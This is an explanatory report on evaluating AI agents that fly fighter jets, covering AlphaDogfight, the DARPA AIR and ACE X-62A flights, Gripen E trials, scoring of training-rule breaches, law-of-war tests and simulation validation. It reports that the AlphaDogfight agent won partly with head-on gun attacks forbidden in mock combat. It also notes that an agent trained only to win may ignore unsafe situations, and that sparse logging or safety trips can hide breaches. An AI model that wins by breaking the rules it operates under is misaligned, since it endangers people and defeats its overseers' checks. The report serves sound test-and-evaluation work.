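DARPA created the AlphaDogfight Trials as a low-risk precursor to flying agents in real aircraft. The eight teams that reached the final stage used software ranging from hand-written rules to systems that relied entirely on machine learning. Every fight was one against one and within visual range. DARPA started with dogfights because pilots must master basic manoeuvres before they learn missions such as escorting other aircraft or attacking air defences.

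The final event took three days. On the first day, the teams' agents fought opponents from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. On the second day, they fought each other from starts that ranged from offensive to defensive. The best four teams entered a knockout tournament on the third day. Each round had 20 fights, all from neutral starts. These four teams could also play a best-of-five match against a graduate of the F-16 weapons instructor course.

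Lockheed Martin's agent won its match 5–0. Heron Systems' agent, which won the tournament, also beat a human pilot 5–0, and its match got most of the public attention. These results were impressive for software that had learned to fly by trial and error. The agents flew a detailed model of the F-16 using the same kinds of control inputs as a pilot, and their opponents were among the best-trained fighter pilots in the air force.

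However, the agents had perfect information about their opponents, which gave them a large advantage. A human pilot has to judge the other jet's position and speed by eye, and can lose sight of it. The score therefore reflected both the agent's skill at manoeuvring and its perfect information, and five fights against a human cannot show how much each contributed. Testers could have separated the two by repeating the match with delayed and noisy data for the agent.

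A more serious problem is that the agent used its head-on attacks against the human pilot, as Pope and colleagues report. Air force training rules forbid head-on gun attacks in mock combat because of the risk of collision, so a pilot who has spent a career under those rules has little practice making or defending against such attacks. The attacks therefore probably contributed to the agent's 5–0 win. The match is the clearest public case of a highly effective agent whose conduct would have been unacceptable in mock combat between real aircraft.

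The 5–0 score does not show how well the agent would fight within the training rules. A head-on shot that breaks those rules might be worth the risk in a war, particularly for a jet with nobody on board, but the agent has to practise with human pilots before anyone can trust it in combat. To test how well it fights within the rules, a team could run the matches again without counting head-on shots. Readers cannot work this out from the published results, which divide the evaluation wins only into those by gun and those in which the opponent flew too low.

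### AIR: real sensors and larger fights

Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) is DARPA's main attempt to test agents in more realistic combat. On its first agent-controlled VENOM flight, in July 2026, a test pilot took off, handed control to the software and later took it back to land. Aerospace America, which reported the flight, put DARPA's investment in AIR at more than $132 million.

According to *AIR*, DARPA's official page for the programme, the work covers subjects that earlier research avoided, including fully integrated sensors, larger engagements, changing conditions and enemy deception. James Valpiani, who managed AIR until the end of July, told Aerospace America that agents on the VENOM jets must use the same sensors, communications and weapon models as the rest of the operational fleet.

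Switching an agent from ready-made data to real sensors is a large change. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025), the ready-made data about an opponent that an agent received on the X-62A might be fewer than 100 values, whereas real sensors can produce megabits every second, which somebody has to convert into a form the agent can use.

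Real sensors can also be wrong. Search, an air force test pilot, gives several examples. A radar warning receiver, which alerts a pilot that a radar is tracking the aircraft, can report threats that do not exist. A radar's measurement of a target's distance or speed can be ambiguous. An infrared camera can lose a target that does not stand out against the sky. If an enemy jams GPS, an aircraft may have to rely on its own motion sensors, whose estimate of its position can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. After 90 minutes, the error would be at least 1.2 nautical miles.

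These faults make it harder to tell why an agent lost. If it had perfect information, its tactics or flying are probably to blame, but if it relied on real sensors, it may have made a good decision based on inaccurate data. To know which part to fix, a test team needs to record both the data the agent received and the actual situation.

Valpiani also said that all earlier air force and DARPA research on AI combat had used some simulation in place of real experience. This was slightly too broad, because the X-62A intercepts that Kohler describes had used live infrared data three months earlier. But those intercepts relied on one added sensor, while a VENOM jet gives the agent access to the equipment of an ordinary F-16.

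AIR plans to make its fights harder in stages, much as the air force does when it trains new pilots. The agents will begin with dogfights, then fight one opponent at growing distances until the jets are beyond visual range. They will then fight two against two, and finally four against four. Valpiani said a new human pilot may need one or two years to become proficient at this last stage. The agents will also face electronic warfare at some point.

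A good score at one stage is only weak evidence about the next, because the task changes. In a dogfight, a tester can measure how long the agent keeps the aircraft's nose pointed at the opponent. Beyond visual range, that measure is almost useless. The timing of the agent's missile shot matters more, as does whether the agent keeps track of the target afterwards and turns away in time to avoid the opponent's missile.

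When the agent flies with wingmen, testers should score the whole team, because an individual win rate would reward an agent that took every easy shot and left its wingmen exposed. A four-against-four fight has 16 possible pairings between the agent's side and the enemy, and two jets may waste missiles on the same target while another enemy goes free. Testers should therefore also count duplicated shots and enemies that nobody engaged. They should choose the human baseline carefully too, since beating pilots in their first month of four-against-four training would mean much less than beating a proficient team.

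Progress up this ladder has been slow to appear in public. Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US* reports that Patrick Highland, Valpiani's successor, plans to move from single aircraft to several over at least a year. At least two months after the July flight, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reported that AI systems routinely flew mock dogfights, but still described combat beyond visual range as the next step.

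The most relevant flight since then may have taken place outside AIR. *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) reports that on 26 October 2026, two of Anduril's uncrewed jets flew coordinated air combat manoeuvres for the first time, using software from Shield AI. This is evidence that the software can coordinate two aircraft in flight, but it does not show how often the pair would beat two opponents who were trying to win.

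DARPA eventually wants to move AIR's agents to uncrewed aircraft, and Valpiani named the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme as their destination. Some of the effectiveness evidence will not apply to those aircraft. An agent's decisions about when to fire a missile might carry over fairly well, but the turn that works best in an F-16 may be impossible or inefficient in a jet with different wings and engine. Testers would have to repeat at least the manoeuvring tests on the new aircraft.

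### The Gripen E flights

In June 2025 the Swedish company Saab announced that Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, had controlled a Gripen E fighter on three flights between 28 May and 3 June. Centaur manoeuvred the jet in combat beyond visual range and signalled to the pilot when to fire. On the third flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D, an older version of the fighter. The team varied the starting distance and speed and cut off some of the data that Centaur normally received from outside the aircraft.

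In some ways these flights were ahead of AIR. They took place more than a year before the first agent-controlled VENOM flight, used a current fighter type, and went straight to combat beyond visual range instead of beginning with dogfights. Varying the starting conditions and removing data also tested the agent better than repeating one easy setup would have. But each fight involved a single opponent, and three flights are too few to estimate a win rate with any precision. Saab's announcement did not include a win rate or a comparison with human pilots, so although the flights are good evidence that the agent could do the job, it is hard to judge from them how well it did.

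### Which results are public

The most detailed public results are still those from AlphaDogfight, which are six years old and come entirely from simulation. Pope and colleagues published wins, losses and draws for 13 versions of their agent against three opponents, along with the starting conditions and reward functions. No flight programme appears to have published anything similar. A count of the X-62A's successful intercepts is public, but officials have not disclosed who won its dogfights. DARPA's announcement of the VENOM flight gave no combat results, and the agency declined to tell Aerospace America which contractors had built the agents. Outsiders therefore cannot compare different developers' agents or tell whether a particular agent is improving.

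Some of this secrecy is justified. Lockheed Martin said the infrared data its agent used was classified. A table of win rates by distance and starting position would show an enemy where the agent is weakest, and a sensor's failure rate would show how to hide from it. There is much less reason to withhold the number of attempts, the general type of opponent or whether that opponent was free to manoeuvre. An enemy would learn little from these facts, but without them nobody outside the programme can judge effectiveness from a count of successes.

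## Checking whether the agent keeps the rules

Officials kept the results of the X-62A's dogfights secret, but in a video that DARPA released in April 2024, an officer said the test campaign had seen "no violations of the training rules". This statement is still the main public evidence that a learned agent can keep the rules of mock combat in a real jet. Its strength as evidence depends on what the team flew and on how anyone would have noticed a violation.

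### The Air Combat Evolution flights

DARPA started the Air Combat Evolution program in 2019 to build trust in combat autonomy, using dogfighting as the test problem. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* quotes a Defense Department summary listing 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that the flights took place in three test windows and that engineers reprogrammed the agents almost every day.

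Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that, after its flights against simulated opponents, the X-62A spent a couple of weeks in September 2023 flying against a real, human-piloted F-16. The team raised the risk in steps. The agent first defended itself against the F-16, then attacked it, and finally met it nose to nose. This order makes sense because the human pilot is behind the agent when it is defending and largely controls how close the jets get, while safety in a nose-to-nose pass depends on both the pilot and the agent.

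Valpiani told reporters that dogfighting is inherently very dangerous, citing dozens of midair collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the past few decades. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the safety pilots never had to disconnect the agent during the dogfights. The programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said they had not needed to in the earlier flights either.

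Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports 21 missions before the dogfights began, while Kohler, writing for the test wing, gives 21 as the total. Kohler's account is more likely to be right because it matches the Defense Department's summary. A tester would most want to know the number of engagements, since a single flight can include several, but officials have not said how many there were.

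The accounts also differ on speed. Lieutenant Colonel Maryann Karlen, then deputy commandant of the Test Pilot School, said the jets got "as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour". According to the magazine, they flew at Mach 2, which is about the top speed of an F-16 and much faster than jets normally dogfight. Karlen was describing nose-to-nose engagements, so her figure is probably the closing speed of two jets each flying at about 600 miles per hour. At that rate, they would close the last 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds.

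In Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight*, Valpiani explains that the programme's test of trust was whether an agent could "achieve the objectives of the dogfighting set while complying with those norms", meaning the written safety and ethical rules that human pilots learn. The Washington Times (2024) notes that the AlphaDogfight winner's developers had not yet trained it to follow the rules that protect pilots, so it would probably have failed this test.

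The definition also lets an agent fly differently from a human, which Valpiani said the agents sometimes did. However, it covers only written norms, and it is not what most researchers mean by trust. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability when the outcome is uncertain. By that definition, a pilot might distrust an agent with a perfect record or put too much trust in one with a bad record. Valpiani's definition is closer to whether an agent deserves trust.

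### What "no violations" covers

In the Defense Department's summary, the agents' safety requirements were to stay within the aircraft's flight limits and to avoid hitting the ground or other aircraft. Their "ethical requirements" were combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire. In practice, the agent should follow the rules for mock combat, fire only when the target is where the weapon can properly be used, and hold fire if a friendly or uninvolved aircraft is in the way.

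According to the summary, the team developed new methods to train and test for these requirements because there was no formal way to verify such software. Valpiani said in the video that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify learned agents in flight-critical systems. The claim of no violations is therefore based on what the team observed in flight, without a mathematical proof that the agents could not break a rule.

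The 21 flights also covered many different agents. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during those flights. Valpiani said that engineers could load changes while the jet waited to take off, and that the crew could switch between versions of an agent in the air. If ten versions each flew a few engagements without violations, that would be a good sign about the team's methods but weak evidence about any one version. Even for a single version, a short run without violations cannot show that violations are rare.

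Another doubt is whether the flights tested the 500-foot minimum separation that the air force normally requires in mock combat. Karlen's closest figure was 2,000 feet. If that was the closest approach of the campaign, the agents never came within 1,500 feet of breaking the rule. They may have learned to keep well clear, or the test plan may have imposed a wider limit for safety, as is sensible when tests build up gradually. If the plan did impose a wider limit, the flights hardly tested the 500-foot rule.

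An agent can break the rule about clear avenues of fire only when a third aircraft is present. The published accounts describe the X-62A fighting one F-16 and do not mention a bystander, real or simulated. If there was none, the flights could not have tested whether the agent keeps this rule.

It is also unclear whether the agents themselves kept the rules. The X-62A had "safety trips", software limits meant to prevent dangerous or unethical actions. The officer who made the claim (Valpiani himself, according to The Debrief's *DARPA’s Groundbreaking “ACE” Program and X-62A Becomes First AI-Controlled Jet to Dogfight*) said the jet's safety features let the team take greater technical risks. Officials have not said how often a trip activated, so the clean record may be partly due to the trips.

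The claim that the AI broke no rules does not show that it flew as safely as a human pilot, although Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* drew that conclusion. Human pilots also complete most training flights without breaking a rule, so a fair comparison would need their violation rate in the same engagements, which nobody has published.

None of this suggests that the claim is false, and flying a learned agent nose to nose with a crewed jet without an accident was an achievement. But the public version of the claim is a single sentence, and a tester would need the measurements behind it.

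### Turning a written rule into a measurement

The U.S. Air Force's rules for air combat training are public and appear in *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022), usually called Air Force Manual 11-214. The 2022 edition came out days before the first agent flew the X-62A. A test team should check for a newer edition and for local supplements before scoring anything, because the rules change. The 2022 edition, for example, dropped low fuel from the required reasons to stop a fight.

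The rule on steep dives is a good one to start with, because it is already a formula. Below 5,000 feet above the ground, a manoeuvring aircraft may dive no more steeply than 45 degrees or one percent of its height in feet, whichever is less. If h is the height in feet, d is the dive angle in degrees, L is the limit and m is the margin, then:

$$L(h) = \min\left(45,\ \frac{h}{100}\right), \qquad m = L(h) - d$$

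At 4,800 feet, one percent of the altitude would give a limit of 48 degrees, so the 45-degree cap applies. At 3,500 feet the limit is 35 degrees, so an agent diving at 38 degrees has a margin of minus 3 degrees and has broken the rule.

A pass-or-fail score doesn't show how serious a breach is, and a breach can worsen quickly because the limit tightens as the aircraft descends. A jet flying at 600 feet per second in a steady 38-degree dive loses about 370 feet every second, so its limit drops by 3.7 degrees every second. The dive is within the limit at 3,800 feet. Less than a second later, at 3,500 feet, it is 3 degrees too steep, and after one more second, nearly 7 degrees. An agent that starts to level off at 3,700 feet and one that holds the dive to 2,500 feet both fail, but the second is far more dangerous. The team should therefore record the worst margin and the length of the breach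 along with the pass-or-fail result.

Even this rule needs interpretation. The manual limits the "dive angle", but its examples describe how far the nose points below the horizon. A jet's nose usually points a little above its direction of travel. At 3,500 feet, where the limit is 35 degrees, a jet with its nose 33 degrees below the horizon may be travelling 38 degrees below it. That dive is legal if the rule refers to the nose, but illegal if it refers to the direction of travel. Height also has to be measured from the ground directly below the jet. When a jet 3,800 feet above a valley floor crosses a 300-foot hill, its height falls to 3,500 feet and its limit drops from 38 degrees to 35. Before the first flight, the team should settle such questions with the people responsible for the rule.

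The table shows how a team could score four of the manual's rules. The results are invented.

| Written rule | What the team records | Result | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5,000 feet, dive no more steeply than 45 degrees or one percent of height | Dive angle and height above the ground | 38 degrees at 3,500 feet | Breach by 3 degrees |
| Stay at least 500 feet from the other aircraft, or 1,000 feet at night | Straight-line distance between the jets | 640 feet, by day | Pass by 140 feet, although the same flight at night would fail by 360 |
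| Stay above 5,000 feet in unrestricted dogfights | Lowest height and time spent below the limit | 4,850 feet, for 2 seconds | Breach by 150 feet |
| Inside 9,000 feet, stop any gun attack made from more than 135 degrees off the target's tail | Distance, angle and trigger position | Trigger held at 4,000 feet and 150 degrees | Breach |

AlphaDogfight's head-on attacks would have broken the gun rule, because every hit in that contest came from well inside 9,000 feet.

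One manoeuvre can break several rules at once. In an unrestricted dogfight, the 38-degree dive at 3,500 feet would also be 1,500 feet below the minimum height. The team should log both breaches but mark them as one event, so that nobody mistakes them for two independent failures.

Measuring margins is useful even when the agent breaks no rules. Suppose one agent's closest passes over 20 runs are all between 510 and 530 feet, and another's are between 900 and 1,500 feet. Neither agent broke the rule, but a small gust or sensor error could push the first below the minimum distance.

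A recorder that logs positions too rarely can also miss a breach. If two jets close at 1,760 feet per second and the recorder logs their positions once a second, the nearest reading may come half a second, or 880 feet, before the closest point. A 400-foot pass, which breaks the rule, could then appear in the data as 967 feet. At ten readings a second, the same pass would appear as no more than 410 feet.

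The team also has to decide which rules apply to the aircraft. The manual's general rules for remotely piloted aircraft require them to stay at least 1,000 feet from crewed aircraft, even when the crews have radio and visual contact. The X-62A had pilots on board, so the 500-foot rule was the natural choice. A 700-foot pass by an uncrewed jet such as the YFQ-44A might be legal or a serious breach, depending on which rule the air force applies.

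### Grading how serious a breach is

The U.S. Air Force manual gives pilots two calls for stopping a mock fight, and a test team can use them to grade breaches. Pilots call "terminate" when a fight has reached a limit but nobody is in danger, for example when an aircraft leaves the assigned airspace, or goes below the minimum height or inside the minimum distance "when safety is not compromised". This stops one fight and lets the rest of a larger exercise continue. Pilots call "knock it off" to stop everyone when safety is at stake, for example because an aircraft has malfunctioned, an unexpected aircraft has entered the area, or a pilot has lost track of what is happening.

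A breach that calls for "terminate" is minor, and one that calls for "knock it off" is serious. The distance between the jets may not be enough to show which kind occurred. Two jets 480 feet apart have broken the rule even if they are separating, but the danger has passed. They may be about to collide if they are converging. The team needs to record how fast the distance was changing at the moment of the breach.

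Testers should assess the reason for each "knock it off" call, not just count the calls, because pilots also make the call when an exercise has met all its aims. Some serious breaches produce no call because neither pilot noticed the danger in time.

The agent may have to make these calls too, since under the manual every participant should stop a fight that has become unsafe. But training an agent only to win gives it no incentive to end a fight it is winning. If it keeps fighting after its opponent's engine fails, measurements of distance and angle won't show the error, so the team has to stage such events and record whether and how quickly the agent reacts. For example, the human pilot could announce a simulated engine failure, or the team could insert an unexpected aircraft into the agent's data.

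### Rules that need judgment

Some of the manual's rules are not numerical. Pilots must stop the fight if "a dangerous situation is developing" or if they lose situational awareness (their understanding of what is happening around them). They must assume their opponents cannot see them and may manoeuvre unpredictably. The manual also allows for "sound aircrew judgement" in situations it does not clearly define.

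A team can turn parts of these rules into measurements. For example, the manual requires an attacking pilot who loses sight of the target to turn away from the target's last known position and make a radio call. The team can create the equivalent situation for an agent by cutting off its data about the opponent in the middle of a fight, then measure whether it turns away, how soon, and whether it reports the loss.

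The team can apply the assumption about opponents by calculating, at each moment, how close the jets would pass if the opponent made the worst turn it could. Suppose the agent flies straight at the other jet, whose pilot pulls away at the last second, and they pass 700 feet apart. If they would otherwise have passed 200 feet apart, the agent kept the 500-foot rule only because the other pilot turned.

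Whether an agent recognises a developing danger is harder to measure with a formula, so a team needs expert assessors to judge it. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, show how much such assessors can add. They tested two software agents against the basic course that the British air traffic company NATS gives its trainees. Hawk followed rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon used an optimisation algorithm to search for efficient routes. Each agent controlled simulated traffic in three half-hour exercises that its developers had not seen. Instructors wrote a report on each exercise, and a separate assessor gave the final grades.

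Aircraft in the exercises had to stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and neither agent broke this rule. Both would have scored perfectly on a safety test that counted only breaches, but the assessors graded both unsatisfactory on safety.

Their reason was that controllers must *ensure* separation, which is a higher standard than keeping it. A controller should give instructions that will keep the aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more, the wind changes or a pilot responds slowly. For example, if one of two aircraft on crossing paths is climbing, the controller should clear it only to a level 1,000 feet below the other. In one assessment of Hawk, assessors found six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe instruction, although the aircraft stayed apart throughout.

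The developers then revised Hawk. In a second round seven months later, it met the assessors' standards for controlling, planning and coordination, but still not the one for safety.

A weakness of expert assessment is that experts disagree. Carvell and colleagues checked this by having at least seven instructors score each of 19 recordings, some of human trainees and some of agents. The average correlation between instructors' scores was 0.59, where 1 would mean they ranked everything in the same order. This is moderate agreement, clearly better than chance but too low for one assessor's opinion to decide a close case. The instructors were about as consistent when scoring agents as when scoring people.

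The study is limited evidence about AI pilots because neither agent had learned by reinforcement learning and all the traffic was simulated. The standard would also need changing, since aircraft in a dogfight fly towards each other on purpose. But the method would transfer well. A team could show recordings of fights to several experienced pilots, without telling them which jet the agent flew, and ask each to mark when they would have stopped the fight. If most of them would have stopped it two seconds before the agent broke off, the team has measured poor judgment, even if no jet crossed a numerical limit.

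Some of the framework for these checks may already exist. Trimble reports in *Debrief* that the agents training at Eglin follow a syllabus much like the one for human F-16 students. If instructors grade the agents as they grade those students, the results would be easier to compare with human performance than most test data.

### Training rules and the law of war

Officials described the training rules as a code of both safety and ethics. A critic could accept every measurement so far and still object that these are mostly the wrong rules. Manual 11-214 exists to stop aircrew from hurting each other in practice. The law of war deals with whom a force may attack and how, and it has three main principles for attacks:

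- Distinction: an attacker may aim only at combatants and military objectives, and never at civilians.
- Proportionality: an attacker may not go ahead if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
- Precaution: an attacker must take feasible steps to check the target and limit civilian harm, and must call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

Mock combat under the manual barely tests any of these. The air force generally reserves the airspace for the aircraft taking part, so there are few other aircraft to mistake for enemies. Every participant is a legitimate target by agreement, and simulated missiles put no civilians at risk. An agent could therefore follow every training rule and still be unable to tell a bomber from an airliner. Some of the training rules might also not apply in a war.

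Hobbs, who leads work on safe autonomy at the Air Force Research Laboratory, and Li make a similar distinction. They point out that people can use a system safely without using it ethically, and vice versa. They also doubt that anyone can build an ethical AI, and think engineers should aim instead for ethical *use* of AI, which keeps the responsibility with people. In their view, calling training rules "ethical requirements" could suggest that an agent that passes has acquired some ethics.

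In a joint statement quoted by Task & Purpose, the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross called for clear international limits on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention.

Keeping the rules is at least a necessary first step. If an agent cannot reliably follow a precise, measurable rule, such as staying 500 feet from another jet, nobody should trust it with a vague one. Many orders in war are also limits that resemble training rules, such as a line the aircraft may not cross or a type of target it may not attack. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said that dogfighting was only "the problem to solve" and that every lesson from it applies to any task for an autonomous system.

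The reply is right about the first step, but Gray's point applies more to test methods than to agents. The team learned how to increase risk gradually, load new software and watch for breaches, which will be useful elsewhere. The agent's good behaviour may not carry over. A human pilot who is careful about keeping a safe distance from other aircraft is probably also careful about identifying targets, because both habits come from the same training and temperament. An agent may learn to keep its distance without learning anything about identifying targets, since the two can depend on entirely separate training.

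The team could partly close the gap by changing the limit between fights without retraining the agent. An agent that stays at least 500 feet away by day and 1,000 feet away when told that night rules apply is following the limit its commander sets, whereas one that always passes at about 800 feet only has a habit that happens to satisfy the day rule. The ability to follow a new limit would be useful in war, even when the training rules no longer apply.

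Tests on a flight range could cover more of distinction than the published X-62A flights appear to have. With simulated weapons, a team could safely fly a business jet that transmits as a civil flight through the area and see whether the agent holds its fire. The agent would have to use its real sensors, because if its data already labeled each aircraft "hostile" or "civilian", the test wouldn't show whether it can tell them apart. The team would also need to include legitimate targets, since an agent that never fires would otherwise get a perfect score.

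Testers can check parts of precaution in a similar way. After the agent begins an attack, they could change the target's identification to civilian or uncertain, then record whether the agent breaks off and whether it does so before the simulated shot. They could also calculate where missed missiles and wreckage would have landed, which matters if a fight takes place over a town.

Testers mostly cannot check proportionality. On a range, they can check whether the agent obeys a commander's order not to fire over a marked area, but not whether the commander drew the area correctly. That depends on how much civilian harm a particular military gain would justify, which no instrument can measure and about which people disagree in good faith. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment for this sort of decision, so the more useful evidence may be how the commander reached it.

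Even the tests of distinction would miss many cases that could arise in a war. A test range has only a few aircraft, and the testers know them all. In a war, an enemy might disguise a military aircraft as a civil one, and a frightened airline crew might ignore every radio call. A team could rehearse some of these cases, but success in twenty of them would be little evidence that the agent could handle one that nobody had thought of.

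### ASIMOV and the attempt to measure ethics

DARPA is trying to fill part of this gap through a programme called ASIMOV. In its call for bids, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), DARPA asks companies for a way to score autonomous weapons against the department's five AI principles, the law of war and the rules of engagement. The programme would produce a benchmark rather than weapons, with separate scores for how ethically difficult a scenario is and how well a system behaves in it.

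The bidders had to break each principle into attributes, and each attribute into measurable behaviour. The results could then become "readiness levels", like the scale engineers use to describe how mature a technology is. A weapon might reach level 5 for "responsible" and level 8 for "equitable".

This breakdown is easy to get wrong. The document's own examples put the ability to shut down a misbehaving system under "reliable", but the department's principles put it under "governable". If a benchmark copied the document's grouping, a weapon with a broken off switch would lose points for reliability but might still score well on governability.

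DARPA planned to judge the benchmarks by three measures. Coverage is the share of scenarios and systems a benchmark can score. Repeatability is how much a score changes when the scenario changes slightly. Compactness, which applies in the second phase, is how few dimensions a benchmark can use while keeping 90% of its earlier coverage.

Repeatability is a sensible requirement for most measurements, but it is harder to apply to ethics, where a small change in the scenario can justify a different score. If moving a truck by 20 metres changes a weapon's score from good to bad, the benchmark may be unstable, or the truck may now be beside a school, in which case the score should change. A benchmark designed to give smooth scores could miss the details that matter most in law.

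For AI pilots, the larger limitation is that ASIMOV's scenarios involve finding targets on the ground, so the benchmark would not directly score an air-to-air agent. The focus on the ground is reasonable, since most civilians are there. The scenarios are also simulated. DARPA acknowledges that artificial data cannot fully reproduce what real sensors pick up, and says it wants to study how a system reasons about a difficult attack, not how well it recognises objects. In practice, the two are hard to separate, because a weapon that mistakes an ambulance for a tank may attack it even if its reasoning is otherwise sound.

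Uncertainty is therefore a large part of the problem. Peggy Wu, a research scientist at the defence company RTX, told The New Republic that her team thinks of a machine's "doubt" as something like probability, and that the computation involved grows very quickly. Testers can at least check whether a system's probability estimates are accurate. If it rates 100 targets as each 90% likely to be military, about 90 of them should be.

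In December 2024, DARPA announced that it had awarded seven contracts (DARPA, 2024). The recipients include Lockheed Martin, whose agent flew the X-62A's intercepts, and an American unit of Saab, the maker of the Gripen. Companies that build military aircraft know the subject well, but they have an interest in benchmarks that their products can pass. DARPA's plan deals with this by having a separate government team evaluate the benchmarks and by taking advice on ethics and law from an outside group.

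The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." The plan allowed 24 months for the work, until about the end of 2026. DARPA's *ASIMOV* page describes the programme's aims but gives no results, so a team testing an AI pilot now would have to write its own measures for anything beyond the training rules.

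## Gathering evidence in simulation before flight

Once a test team has chosen its measures, most of its results will come from simulation, because real flights are scarce and a simulated crash hurts nobody. Testing usually goes through five stages: mass simulation, high-fidelity simulation, tests of the real flight computer connected to a simulated aircraft, ground tests and flight. Each stage is slower and more expensive than the one before, but replaces more of the model with real equipment.

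### What each stage can establish

Mass simulation uses a simplified model of the aircraft that runs much faster than real time. Its results apply only to that model, but it is the best way to measure how an agent's win rate changes with its starting position or opponent, and almost the only way to find rare breaches of the rules. If an agent passes too close to its opponent once in 5,000 fights, a team that simulates 100,000 fights will see about 20 cases, while a team that flies 50 will probably see none.

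High-fidelity simulation adds details such as the jet's own flight control software, sensor errors and realistic missiles. It allows fewer runs, so a team usually uses it only for its best agents and hardest scenarios. Human pilots can fly the same fights for comparison, or watch the agent from the simulator's cockpit and point out manoeuvres that look dangerous but break no numerical rule.

The term "high-fidelity" has no fixed meaning, though. The Air Force Research Laboratory (2023) applied it to the millions of hours that the XQ-58A's agents spent in AFSIM, a military program for simulating combat, without saying how closely the simulation matched the jet's handling. A detailed simulator may also use the same aerodynamic data as the simple one, in which case an error in the data affects both and their agreement proves very little.

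Teams should use hardware-in-the-loop tests, which run the agent on the aircraft's actual computer, to find faults like the AlphaDogfight agent's trouble with graphics processors. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) describes two more faults, both found while flying a small interceptor drone. The agent had trained on data that arrived 40 to 50 times a second, but in early flights the drone supplied only 10 to 20 updates a second. The agent also received a clock showing how long the engagement had lasted. Because the drone's software kept running between engagements, the clock soon reached values far beyond those in training, and the agent behaved unpredictably. A bench test with the real computer and software could have exposed both faults before take-off.

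These tests run in real time, so 1,000 five-minute fights take about 83 hours. That is enough to look for frozen commands, late responses and unexplained disconnections, which matter a great deal for reliability. The tests add little evidence about effectiveness, because the air and the opponent are still simulated.

Ground tests put the agent in the real jet, with its wiring, control surfaces and disconnect switch. The team can check that the jet carries the right software version, that a command to roll left moves the correct surfaces, and that the pilot can take over. Because the jet is parked, these tests cannot show whether the agent wins engagements or keeps a safe distance from other aircraft. Kohler reports that testers finished all the ground work for two X-62A campaigns within three months before flying both in April 2026.

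A flight test exercises the whole system together, but in few conditions. The Air Force Research Laboratory's agents flew ten sorties on the X-62A before their first flight on the XQ-58A Valkyrie. Those sorties could show whether the agents' training carried over to a real jet, but not how they would handle the Valkyrie, which has a different airframe and engine. An official on the laboratory's project said it was "critical" to fly the agents to "validate the difference from the simulator to live flights".

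Teams also return to simulation after flights. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes early X-62A flights in which pilots found the company's agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gun shot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied its closing speed to its distance from the target, and engineers added this to the training. The company says precision and safety improved immediately, but gives no figures. A simulator can record closing speed, but someone has to judge how fast is too fast, and in this case that required pilots in the jet.

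Different organisations often run different stages, which makes the results hard to combine. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) notes that contractors, developmental testers and operational testers have different objectives and work at different levels of realism. For every run, each should at least record the agent version, the simulator version and the starting conditions, so that a later team can tell which results describe the agent it is about to fly.

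### Checking the simulator against flight

Simulated results are evidence about a real aircraft only if somebody has shown that the simulator predicts what the aircraft does. Engineers divide this work into verification, which checks that the program correctly carries out the equations its designers intended, and validation, which checks that those equations match the real aircraft closely enough for the planned use.

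After their flights, van Hamersveld and colleagues discovered that their training program had confused two frames of reference, which made turning about twice as hard as it should have been. This was a failure of verification. The agent still intercepted targets in flight, so a successful flight does not prove that the simulator was right.

A better test of the simulator is to predict the results of a flight before making it. The team runs each test point in the simulator and writes down the expected path, the closest distance to the other jet, the margin for each rule and the largest error it will accept. It then flies the test point and compares the results. Since no pilot can start a manoeuvre exactly as planned, the team should also rerun the simulator with the recorded starting position, speed and wind. If the rerun matches the flight but the original prediction did not, the difference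 in starting conditions probably caused the mismatch.

When even the rerun does not match, the team needs to know whether the aircraft model or the agent's reactions caused the difference. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (2020) describes two measures for this, both of which compare real and simulated motion at each moment t:

$$g_t = \lVert y_t^{\text{real}} - y_t^{\text{sim}} \rVert_1$$

Here y is the drone's motion, and the bars mean the absolute differences summed over its components. Engineers measure the "actuation playback gap" by feeding the motor commands recorded in flight into the simulator. The commands are identical, so any gap comes from the aircraft model. For the "set-point playback gap", the controller receives the same instructions in simulation and in flight but computes its own motor commands, so the gap also includes its reactions.

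Suppose a simulated F-16 stays within 20 feet of the real jet's position over ten seconds when it replays the recorded commands, but ends up 600 feet away when the agent flies it. The aircraft model is then fairly good, and the larger gap arises because the agent makes different decisions in response to small differences. No simulator could predict each fight exactly in that case, so the team would have to compare the spread of results over many fights.

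A comparison of simulation with flight must also use the quantity that the claim is about. In *ASTER* (2026), a learned controller flew a quadrotor with a hanging load through a single loop. Its top speed was 4.01 metres per second in flight and 3.83 in simulation, a difference of about 5%. But the loop took 37% longer in flight, at 1.34 seconds compared with 0.98 in simulation. A tester who compared only top speeds would have thought the simulator was accurate.

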